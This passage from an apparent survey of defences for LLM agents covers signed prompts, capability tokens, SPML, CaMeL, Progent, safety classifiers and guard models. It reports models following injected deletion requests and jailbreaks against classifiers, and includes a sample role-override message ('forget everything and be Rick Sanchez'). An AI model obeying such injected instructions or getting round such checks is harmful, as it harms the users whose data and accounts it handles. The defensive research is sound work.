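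Every prompt in their system has a text, an identifier, a reference to its parent, a policy and a signature over all of these. A derived prompt also carries its parent's signature and the full text and signature of the root prompt, which is what the user originally asked for. The policy lists allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints such as read-only access. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

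A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

Permissions can never grow from one prompt to the next, because intersecting the sets of allowed resources cannot add a resource and taking the union of the sets of denied resources cannot remove one. Rajagopalan and Rao present this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from the definitions.

Software at each tool verifies the signature and applies the combined policy before the tool acts, so the tool will refuse to open a denied file even if an injection has completely fooled the model. In Prompt Fencing, by contrast, the model makes the final decision. For the mail assistant, a request to summarise the morning's mail could start with a read-only policy, so that no email could cause a deletion. A request to delete the morning's newsletters is harder to protect because it needs permission to delete. If that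 permission covers the whole inbox, an injected email may still influence which messages are deleted.

The system protects the agent's history with a hash chain. After each step it computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

where σ is the signature on the request that authorised the step. If someone later inserts a line into the history saying that the user is an administrator, the hashes no longer match. The chain cannot help if the false line arrives inside a genuine tool result, because it then records the line faithfully.

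Rajagopalan and Rao report that they detected 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they don't give the number of trials, so the figure is hard to interpret. In one of their examples, the attack tries to read a file with "cred" in its name, and the policy denies access to files of that kind. This is little evidence that the system would protect a secret in a file with an innocent name. To catch attacks that rephrase a forbidden request, they rely on an optional language model that scores how far a step has drifted from the root prompt, which is not a cryptographic guarantee. They acknowledge the system's main limits, which are that it can't tell whether the policies it enforces are complete, verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

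### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true, that the signer had the right to give the order, or that the user wants it carried out.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 to a merchant identified by a short name. Another program looks up the merchant's account number, replaces it with the attacker's, and signs the result. The signature is valid, but it shows only which program produced the payment order, not that the account belongs to the merchant. The paper proposes requiring separate signed evidence from a trusted directory for the change from name to account number, which still depends on the directory being right.

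*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that includes the comparison Peh left out. One agent reads a user's request and lists its mandatory requirements. Other agents use the list to propose a decision, and ordinary code checks the decision against it. When an attacker altered an unsigned list on its way between agents, the system went through with a decision that broke the user's requirements 79.2% of the time. This never happened with signed lists. In nearly every case, the system detected the tampering and stopped without restoring the original list, so the user's task remained undone.

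The researchers then used a single hostile line to corrupt the list as the first agent wrote it, before it was signed. Bad decisions rose sharply in all three main models, even though the signatures were valid.

| Model | Bad decisions, signed list, no attack | Bad decisions, signed list, attack before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

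Extra checks before signing stopped all of these attacks, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests in the three models. These results are a best case, because the researchers had built the checks' word lists from the attack templates.

Requiring several signatures makes a false claim harder to authorise. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the smallest number of signers whose joint approval is enough, which is one if a single signature suffices and two if the rule requires any two out of three. In the paper's tests, two models that received invalid proofs of approval still asked for the protected action, such as a payment, in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool checked the proofs itself and carried out none of these requests. But a false claim with a valid proof from a compromised signer could pass. The two-out-of-three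 rule also assumes that the signers are independent, so a second signature adds little if the same email can mislead two agents that hold keys.

### The confused deputy

David C likened a language model to a deputy that outsiders can confuse. With signed prompts, the confused deputy may also be a trusted program that signs whatever passes through it. If a program saves notes from incoming mail to the assistant's memory and signs each one, text from a hostile email can end up in a properly signed note.

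*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measures how far checks outside the model can limit the damage. The October 2026 revision withdraws several of the first version's main claims and adds a test on real files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where deletions do no harm.

Leong's monitor checks that each memory record carries a valid HMAC tag, a code computed from the record with a secret key, before the record reaches the model. Before the agent deletes a file, the monitor also checks for a capability token, which permits one kind of action in one folder. The model never sees the token, so the model can't leak or alter it. The test covered GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

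| What the test tried | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records | 750 | The monitor rejected all 750 |
| Signed record asking for a deletion, no token | 150 | Models tried to delete in 105 trials; no file went |
| Signed record, token for one folder, target outside it | 108 | Models made 86 attempts; no file went |
| Signed record, token for one folder, target inside it | 42 | Deletions in 31 trials |
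| Deletion approved by the owner, inside the folder | 150 | Deletions in 120 trials |

The 750 rejections are limited evidence of security, as Leong acknowledges. The monitor is built to reject any wrong tag before a model runs, so the test shows that the code works but does not estimate how well it would withstand an adaptive attacker. The details of the code still matter, because in 34 of the attempts outside the folder the path appeared to lie inside it, and a simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

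The 31 deletions out of 42 are the more important result. Somebody had signed the record, the token was valid and the file was in the permitted folder, so the monitor allowed the deletions, as its policy required. It could not distinguish the attacker's deletions from the owner's. The models hardly distinguished them either, carrying out 74% of the attacker's requests and 80% of the owner's. Both figures are somewhat low because the test's length limit cut off some of Claude's answers. With a higher limit, the models carried out 36 of the attacker's 42 requests and 144 of the owner's 150.

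A stronger signature would not change this. HMAC uses the same key to create and check a tag, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid that weakness. Xiaobo Chen and colleagues, who had also used HMAC in their experiment, later re-signed all 832 stored lists with public-key signatures. Every verdict stayed the same, and the lists that an attacker had corrupted before signing still passed.

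The checks are still worth having if they cover every route into the model. Signing memory records does not stop a fake tool result, for example. In a separate simulation with 37 models, which used prepared conversations and no running monitor, Leong replaced unverified text with a notice that verification had failed. The average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. Most of the remaining successful attacks were on older OpenAI models, which sometimes went ahead with a deletion even after the hostile text had been removed.

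None of this does much to stop the hostile employee, who is an authorised signer. Suo's encoder would turn a request to delete the evidence into "toeowx", as it would any other deletion, and a token for the whole shared mailbox would allow it. A token that excludes messages belonging to an open fraud inquiry would stop the request, but somebody has to write that exception in a form that software can enforce.

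## Domain-specific languages: writing the agent's limits as code

A domain-specific language is made for a single purpose, as SQL is for database queries. It can express less than a general-purpose programming language, but programs written in it are short and precise enough for software to check. System prompts lack this precision. They often run to several hundred words of English, and a developer can easily contradict an earlier instruction without noticing.

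Jing and colleagues cite System Prompt Meta Language (SPML) as their example of a domain-specific language. SPML checks the text that a user sends. Later languages mostly limit what the agent can do instead.

### SPML: comparing a message with the bot's definition

Sharma, Gupta and Grossman (2024) designed *SPML* for chatbots with a single purpose, such as forecasting the weather or helping with code. They assume the attacker is the user, who knows the system prompt and can start any number of conversations. StruQ does not address hostile users.

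The developer defines the bot as a list of properties, such as its name, role and tone, and gives each a value. A property can also have a type, which is a description in English, such as a four-digit number between 1900 and 2023 for a year of birth. When the developer compiles the definition, GPT-3.5 checks that each value fits its type. The compiler then removes the types and flattens the definition into a list of simple statements, called the intermediate form. A language model turns this list into an ordinary system prompt.

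The intermediate form can also be used to screen messages before they reach the bot. In the paper's example, a user tells a coding assistant named "Code Copilot" to forget everything and be Rick Sanchez, a fictional character.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the definition | chatbot property Name = "Code Copilot" |
| Empty the values | chatbot property Name = (blank) |
| GPT-3.5 fills the blank from the user's message | chatbot property Name = "Rick Sanchez" |
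| Join the original and the filled version | Name has two values, "Code Copilot" and "Rick Sanchez" |
| GPT-3.5 compares the two values | They conflict, so SPML blocks the message |

A question about a programming error would leave the name blank. SPML deletes blank properties, so it would have nothing to compare and would let the message through. SPML checks what a message would change, so it doesn't have to recognise an attacker's phrasing. In a second example, a user drew a weather bot into a role-play under another name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both adopted the new name, and neither identified the message as an attack when asked to screen it. SPML found new values for the bot's name, role and audience.

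The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a benchmark of 1,871 system prompts and about 20,000 user messages. The "unsafe" messages openly contradict something in the bot's definition. The other attacks disguise such a contradiction with techniques from jailbreak collections or from Tensor Trust and Gandalf, two sets of attacks originally meant to extract a password.

| Messages | Error | SPML | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
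|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests | Wrongly blocked | 9.95% | 3.12% | 6.07% |
| Unsafe | Missed | 10.09% | 27.57% | 11.68% |
| Jailbreak | Missed | 1.29% | 4.31% | 28.32% |
| Tensor Trust | Missed | 5.96% | 3.93% | 29.56% |
| Gandalf | Missed | 10.73% | 6.84% | 12.97% |

According to the paper's abstract, SPML surpasses GPT-4, but these figures only partly support that. SPML missed fewer of the unsafe and jailbreak messages, but missed more of the other two kinds and blocked about three times as many safe requests. SPML does better against GPT-3.5, which is arguably a fairer baseline because SPML uses GPT-3.5 for both filling and comparing. Dividing the job into these two steps made a weak model much better at catching disguised attacks.

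The wrongly blocked requests would matter a great deal in practice. If one message in a hundred were a jailbreak, then out of 10,000 messages SPML would catch about 99 of the 100 jailbreaks but also block about 985 harmless requests. Roughly ten of every eleven blocked messages would be harmless.

SPML can also check only the properties that the developer has declared, since there is no blank to fill for an undeclared one. The benchmark could not reveal this weakness, because the researchers wrote each attack to contradict an instruction in the bot's definition. Although the definition is code, language models fill in the blanks and make the comparison. The model that fills in the blanks has to read the attacker's message, which may mislead it too. Sharma, Gupta and Grossman acknowledge the method is not foolproof, but did not test attacks aimed at this step.

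For the mail assistant, the developer might write:

```
Assistant.Role = "mail assistant"
Assistant.Deletion = "only when staff ask, never mail in an open fraud inquiry"
```

If the hostile employee says that the inquiry rule no longer applies, the filled-in value contradicts the original and SPML should block the message. If the employee instead asks the assistant to delete three messages from March, the request doesn't contradict the definition, because SPML cannot detect that those messages are evidence. SPML would not check a stranger's email, since it screens only what the user types.

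### Enforcement at the tool call

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a later paper by two of SPML's three authors, takes a different approach. It describes a system that gives agents permissions, each pairing a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for October 2026. Software intercepts every tool call the agent makes and allows it only if the granted permissions cover it. This also helps when nobody is attacking. For example, an agent trying to schedule a meeting could not delete an existing event to make room unless it had permission to delete.

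This kind of limit, unlike StruQ's learned separation, holds even when an attack has completely fooled the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) demonstrates this with an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini on banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo and gave it access only to the functions each task needed. Under attack, the model attempted 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel refused them all. Choosing the permissions is harder, because a task often needs the same function that an attacker wants to use.

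### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, such as emails, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name, a date or a summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

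If a user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan would fetch the messages, pass them to the quarantined model and display the result. A hostile email could spoil the summary, but it could not add a deletion step, because the plan was already written without one.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If the user asks the agent to message Bob and it looks up his address in a chat channel, an attacker could post a false address there. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries these records into any later calculation that uses the value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, includes a mail task in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address still carries its untrusted label when it reaches the "to" field.

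Before each tool call, a policy inspects these records. CaMeL's policies are Python functions that allow or deny the call, so CaMeL needs no separate policy language. For the mail assistant, the company's developer might write something like this:

```
def delete_email_policy(message_id, sources, inquiry_ids):
    if "email text" in sources:
        return deny("an email chose this message")
    if message_id in inquiry_ids:
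        return deny("open fraud inquiry")
    return allow()
```

The first check stops the text of an email from determining which message the agent deletes. The second check relies on a list of messages that the company's investigators would have to maintain.

Such rules also block legitimate work. A rule that allows messages only to trusted addresses would block the attacker's address, but also Bob's real one, because both come from the same chat channel. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, checks a plan against its policies before anything runs and returns any plan that fails to the planning model for repair. This avoids wasting computation on a task that the interpreter would stop halfway. However, the check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

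### Progent: a list of permitted calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language made for writing permissions. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a recipient's name or a maximum amount. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For a request to delete the morning's newsletters, a simplified policy might be:

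```
forbid delete_email when message_id in [4102, 4117, 4120]
allow  read_emails  when date == "today"
allow  delete_email when folder == "Newsletters"
```

The company would write the prohibition, which protects the messages in the fraud inquiry and applies to every task. A language model writes the other two rules from the user's request. It can also revise them as the agent learns more, since no one can tell at the start which tools a task such as "do what Alice's email asks" will need.

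Revision gives attackers an opening, because the model that revises the rules reads text that they may have written. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy would allow any additional call, someone or something has to approve the policy. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

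When GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the rules, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without revisions reduced attack success to 2.5%, and having a person review the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Adding Progent to Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained to resist injections, reduced attack success from 4.8% to 0.3%.

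To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically. The solver's verdict therefore made no difference, and the 1.0% figure doesn't test Progent's formal guarantee. The result mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules even when some of the text it read was hostile. That is useful, but the solver is supposed to constrain this kind of learned judgement.

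### What the rules leave open and what they block

The standard AgentDojo attack behind these results is now much less effective. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that it no longer worked on their undefended agent, which ran on a newer model, so a low success rate would not have shown whether the defences worked. They instead gave each defence 3,551 possible tool calls, some needed for the task and some not, and recorded which ones it would allow.

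Their measure of open privilege is

Σ w(c) over the unneeded calls that the defence allows ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls

The weight w(c) is 1 for a harmless read and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A list that names the permitted tools but does not limit their arguments scores 35.5%. A list with exactly the right arguments, which the researchers derived from the benchmark's own solutions, scores 0.2%. For the results in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or the plan.

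| | CaMeL | Progent | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without the defence | 86.6% | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Tasks completed with the defence | 64.9% | 87.6% | 50.5% |
| Open privilege | 9.0% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Attacks whose actions it would allow, of 609 | 16 | 34 | 46 |
| Legitimate calls refused, of 1,432 | 594 | 325 | 442 |

The three systems' confidence intervals for open privilege overlap too heavily to rank them, but the differences in usefulness are much larger. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points and Progent did not reduce it, although with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the reductions were 4.1 and 5.2 points respectively. AC4A reduced it the most with either model. AC4A's creator, Reshabh Sharma, is also the first author of the Ajar paper, so bias in favour of his own system seems unlikely. A bigger concern is that AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of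 the labels that mark calls as needed or unneeded. The rest depend on the researchers' own rules.

One task shows the trade-off. The agent reads a landlord's notice that the rent will rise by 100, and must raise a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused the correct change, presumably because the new amount came from a file that an attacker could have altered. Progent allowed it, but would also have allowed a payment of zero or one cent.

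All three also leave the agent's text output unprotected. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only text, as well as attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one product over another. CaMeL's quarantined model can likewise return a false summary, and an employee who acts on it may do damage that the agent was prevented from doing.

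### The work of writing rules

Even a simple task can take several rules. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses the example of sending Alice the public part of a private report once. A policy that requires the text to be public and the address to come from the company directory still lets the agent send Alice unrelated public text. The paper therefore adds a rule that the text must come from the program that removes the private fields. But an attacker could get the agent to run a different document through that program, so the policy also needs a rule about the program's input. The software can't work out these requirements for itself, so a missing rule leaves a gap.

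Changing a policy is also risky. Suppose an agent may empty folder B once and folder A once, and the software always uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then broadens the permission for B to cover either folder. If the agent now empties A first, it uses up the broadened permission. It can then empty A again, which the old policy forbade, but it can no longer empty B, which the old policy allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 revisions they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. However, a revision that the checker approves can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two breaks no existing task, but it would let Alice receive the report twice.

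AC4A moves some of the work to the makers of calendars, mail programs and other applications, who must define resources and specify which permission each function requires. Progent gives most of it to a language model, which saves labour but makes the rules less predictable. When Sharma, Lin and colleagues ran Progent again on identical input, 5% to 7% of its decisions changed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone, and warns that hostile tool results may cause the update step to loosen those policies. The approval step is meant to catch this, but it depends on a person reading the requests carefully.

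### When the user's request is the attack

CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted. CaMeL turns the request into the program that the agent runs, and Progent derives the agent's permissions from it. If the employee under investigation asks the mail assistant to delete three incriminating messages, CaMeL's planning model would write a plan that deletes them, and Progent's model would write a rule that allows it, unless the models' safety training made them refuse. Tracking the origin of the data would not prevent the deletion, because the message numbers come from the trusted user.

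Tests with hostile users suggest that general rules about actions do little to stop them. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, gave harmful tasks directly to an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attacks succeeded 66.3% of the time without a defence and 63.9% with ClawKeeper, a hand-written set of limits on actions. Action rules that a language model had repeatedly revised after failures reduced the rate to 53.0%. Written security guidance for the agent's model, revised in the same way, reduced it to 16.9%. These results suggest that many harmful tasks consist of actions that each look ordinary. The tests did not include CaMeL, Progent or rules for one company's records, so they don't show how well a specific prohibition would work.

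A specific prohibition can stop the employee if someone else writes it and the employee can't override it. The inquiry checks in the two sample policies above stop the employee this way, much as a signed permission that excluded those messages would. Agenra makes the arrangement explicit by requiring every action to satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application. Sharma and Grossman suggest that in a company, supervisors or the legal department might grant the permissions.

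The prohibition then has to cover every route to the same result. If the assistant can also move messages, the employee could ask it to put the evidence in a folder that the mail server empties each night, and a rule about the deletion tool would not apply. The list of protected messages also has to be up to date before the request arrives. For some requests, no such list is possible. Sending a fraudulent invoice may involve the same email tool and the same kind of arguments as sending a genuine one, so something has to judge what the text says to tell them apart.

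## Safety classifiers: screening requests and answers

A safety classifier screens text by its meaning, which rules about tools and arguments cannot do. It is usually a language model much smaller than the one it protects. It scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and ordinary code blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A company can retrain the classifier when new attacks appear without changing the protected model.

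An input classifier reads the request before it reaches the model. An output classifier reads the answer, which may reveal harm that the wording of the request hid. A classifier can also work from the protected model's activations instead of the text, like the probes that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. Using activations takes very little extra computation, but only someone who runs the model can use them.

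The Adversarial Prompt Shield was an early input classifier with only 66 million parameters. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, trained it on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and added random words and punctuation to some of them as a simple imitation of the strings that automated attacks append to requests. Such attacks succeeded 90.8% of the time on Vicuna, an open model, and 84.6% of the time when OpenAI's moderation classifier screened the requests. The best version of the shield reduced the success rate to 40.0%, while a version trained without these additions reduced it only to 67.0%. The attacks targeted Vicuna and not the shield, so an attacker who knew about the shield might have done better.

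### Thresholds and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Researchers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Many papers combine them into one score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

As with SPML, precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so it is right in only about 2% of its alarms. In general,

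precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. When *b* is this small, precision depends mostly on *f*. Catching every harmful request would leave precision at about 2%, while reducing *f* to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

On a benchmark where half the texts are harmful, 99.5% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct, so the benchmark hides the problem. In real traffic, nearly all users banned after a single flag would be banned by mistake. A flag is more useful as a reason to stop one answer or run a more careful check.

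### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built an input classifier and an output classifier to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a field. They were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice building such a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of limited use.

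The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers also translated and reworded these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. They added harmless requests collected from contractors and fine-tuned both classifiers on the combined data. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

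The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading the answer. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Training minimises

L = λ·L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is an error measure that penalises confident mistakes most. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the fine-tuning from distorting the model too much, and λ sets its weight. As training proceeds, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces the current one, because the software cannot undo a decision to stop.

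To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers with the full detail of an unprotected model.

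But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers built a version that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on automated attacks concerning chemical weapons. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to answer requests by 23.7%.

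The low refusal rate and the bounty programme's result therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical version. The practical version was tested against a prepared set of attacks, including some designed to get past classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to that version's answers.

### The 2026 successor

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some answers looked harmless to the output classifier because it couldn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. These attacks also make the protected model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers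 still took the attacks seriously, because the gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues arranged the checks in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

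In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. It computes

pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. By the paper's estimate, such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't cause an alarm. The probe passed on about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and for these exchanges the system combined both stages' scores. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes.

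| System | Added computation, relative to the older pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The savings in the table are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a gap as wide as the one between the first and last rows would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The protected model and some of the questions and bounties also changed between tests. The improvement in refusals is also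 smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own figure for the older pair is 0.073%.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

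The refusal rate also limits the share of refusals that can be correct. At a rate of 0.05%, the system refuses 500 of every million requests. If 100 of those million were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes. Few users would notice, however, because mistaken refusals would affect only 1 request in 2,500.

### Open guard models

Developers who cannot build their own classifier can download one, usually called a guard model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages. They label each text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers choose between two thresholds by deciding whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

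Whether strict or loose mode works better depends on whose rules the developer wants to apply. On requests from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the largest model's F1 score is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model's average of 90.0 uses the higher-scoring mode for each benchmark, so a developer who has to choose a mode in advance should expect a lower average. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* reports that the four-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall of the guards it compared, at 84%, while some larger guards missed up to 75% of unsafe content.

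A guard that screens an answer as it appears must also decide when to stop it. Stopping too early may cut off a safety lecture, while waiting may let the user read the harmful part. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) stops the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The guard at first relied on a shortcut. In 97.8% of the unsafe training answers the harm began at the first token, so the guard could learn to judge the request and ignore the answer. It correctly handled only 13.9% of pairs containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. Training on 106,043 additional answers, many of which turned harmful partway through, raised its average F1 score from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of its false alarms. With 0.8 billion parameters, it scored 2.6 points higher than the best streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

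Activation-based screening is also available for open models. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds a detector with 15.6 million parameters to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and reports results competitive with separate guard models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

### Harmless words, unauthorised actions

All these classifiers look for harmful content, and Lenin and colleagues state that their guard does not cover tool calls. This is a serious limit for an agent, because the words "delete these messages" contain nothing harmful for a content classifier to flag, even if the instruction comes from a stranger's email or the messages are evidence in a fraud inquiry.

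*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving several guards recorded steps from agents' work and asking whether the next tool call was safe. In the AgentHarm recordings, the danger came from the user's request, while in the AgentDojo recordings, the request was harmless and the danger came from injected instructions. The last column of the table was calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

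| Guard | Unsafe AgentHarm steps caught | Unsafe AgentDojo steps caught | Safe AgentDojo steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a guard | 96.2% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 89.5% | 7.4% |

Qwen3Guard caught most of the harmful requests but only six of the 352 steps that followed an injection. GPT-4o caught all 352 but also flagged most of the safe steps. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for this task, checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack in the agent's history, and whether the action is safe.

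Even TS-Guard's false-alarm rate of 7.4% is high for an agent that works in many steps. If false alarms were independent, more than half of harmless ten-step tasks would trigger at least one. Stopping the agent at every alarm would therefore disrupt much legitimate work. Mou and colleagues instead return the guard's explanation to the agent, which can then choose another action. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks.

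*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, covering 12 kinds of risk in more than 1,000 recorded runs, including injections, privacy leaks and plain errors such as made-up information. General-purpose models consistently did better than specialised guards. Across the 20 models, performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data, the format used for tool calls, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, so a good score on jailbreak benchmarks is a poor reason to choose a guard for an agent. The models' accuracy improved later in a run, when they had more of the agent's behaviour to judge.

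Jing and colleagues point out that the whole run matters because a single call may look harmless when the full sequence is unsafe. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) give the example of an agent that is supposed to check an invoice but pays it instead. The supplier and amount are correct, but the user authorised only a review. To isolate this kind of error, they took pairs of runs from TraceSafe that had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool. Three guard models did no better than chance at telling which run was unsafe. Yet a simple measurement of the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so the activations contained information about the difference that the verdicts did not reflect.

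Jiao and Anderson then trained a classifier on the activations of an ordinary four-billion-parameter model. It scored an average of 86.2 across six benchmarks of agent behaviour, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard. Much of that lead came from training on examples from the same benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of the training, the classifier averaged 65.7 and the best open guard 61.1. Under that condition, the classifier scored 48.3 on TraceSafe, practically the same as Llama Guard 3. A developer who wants the larger gain would probably need labelled examples of the agent's own work.

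### Injection detectors and checks on actions

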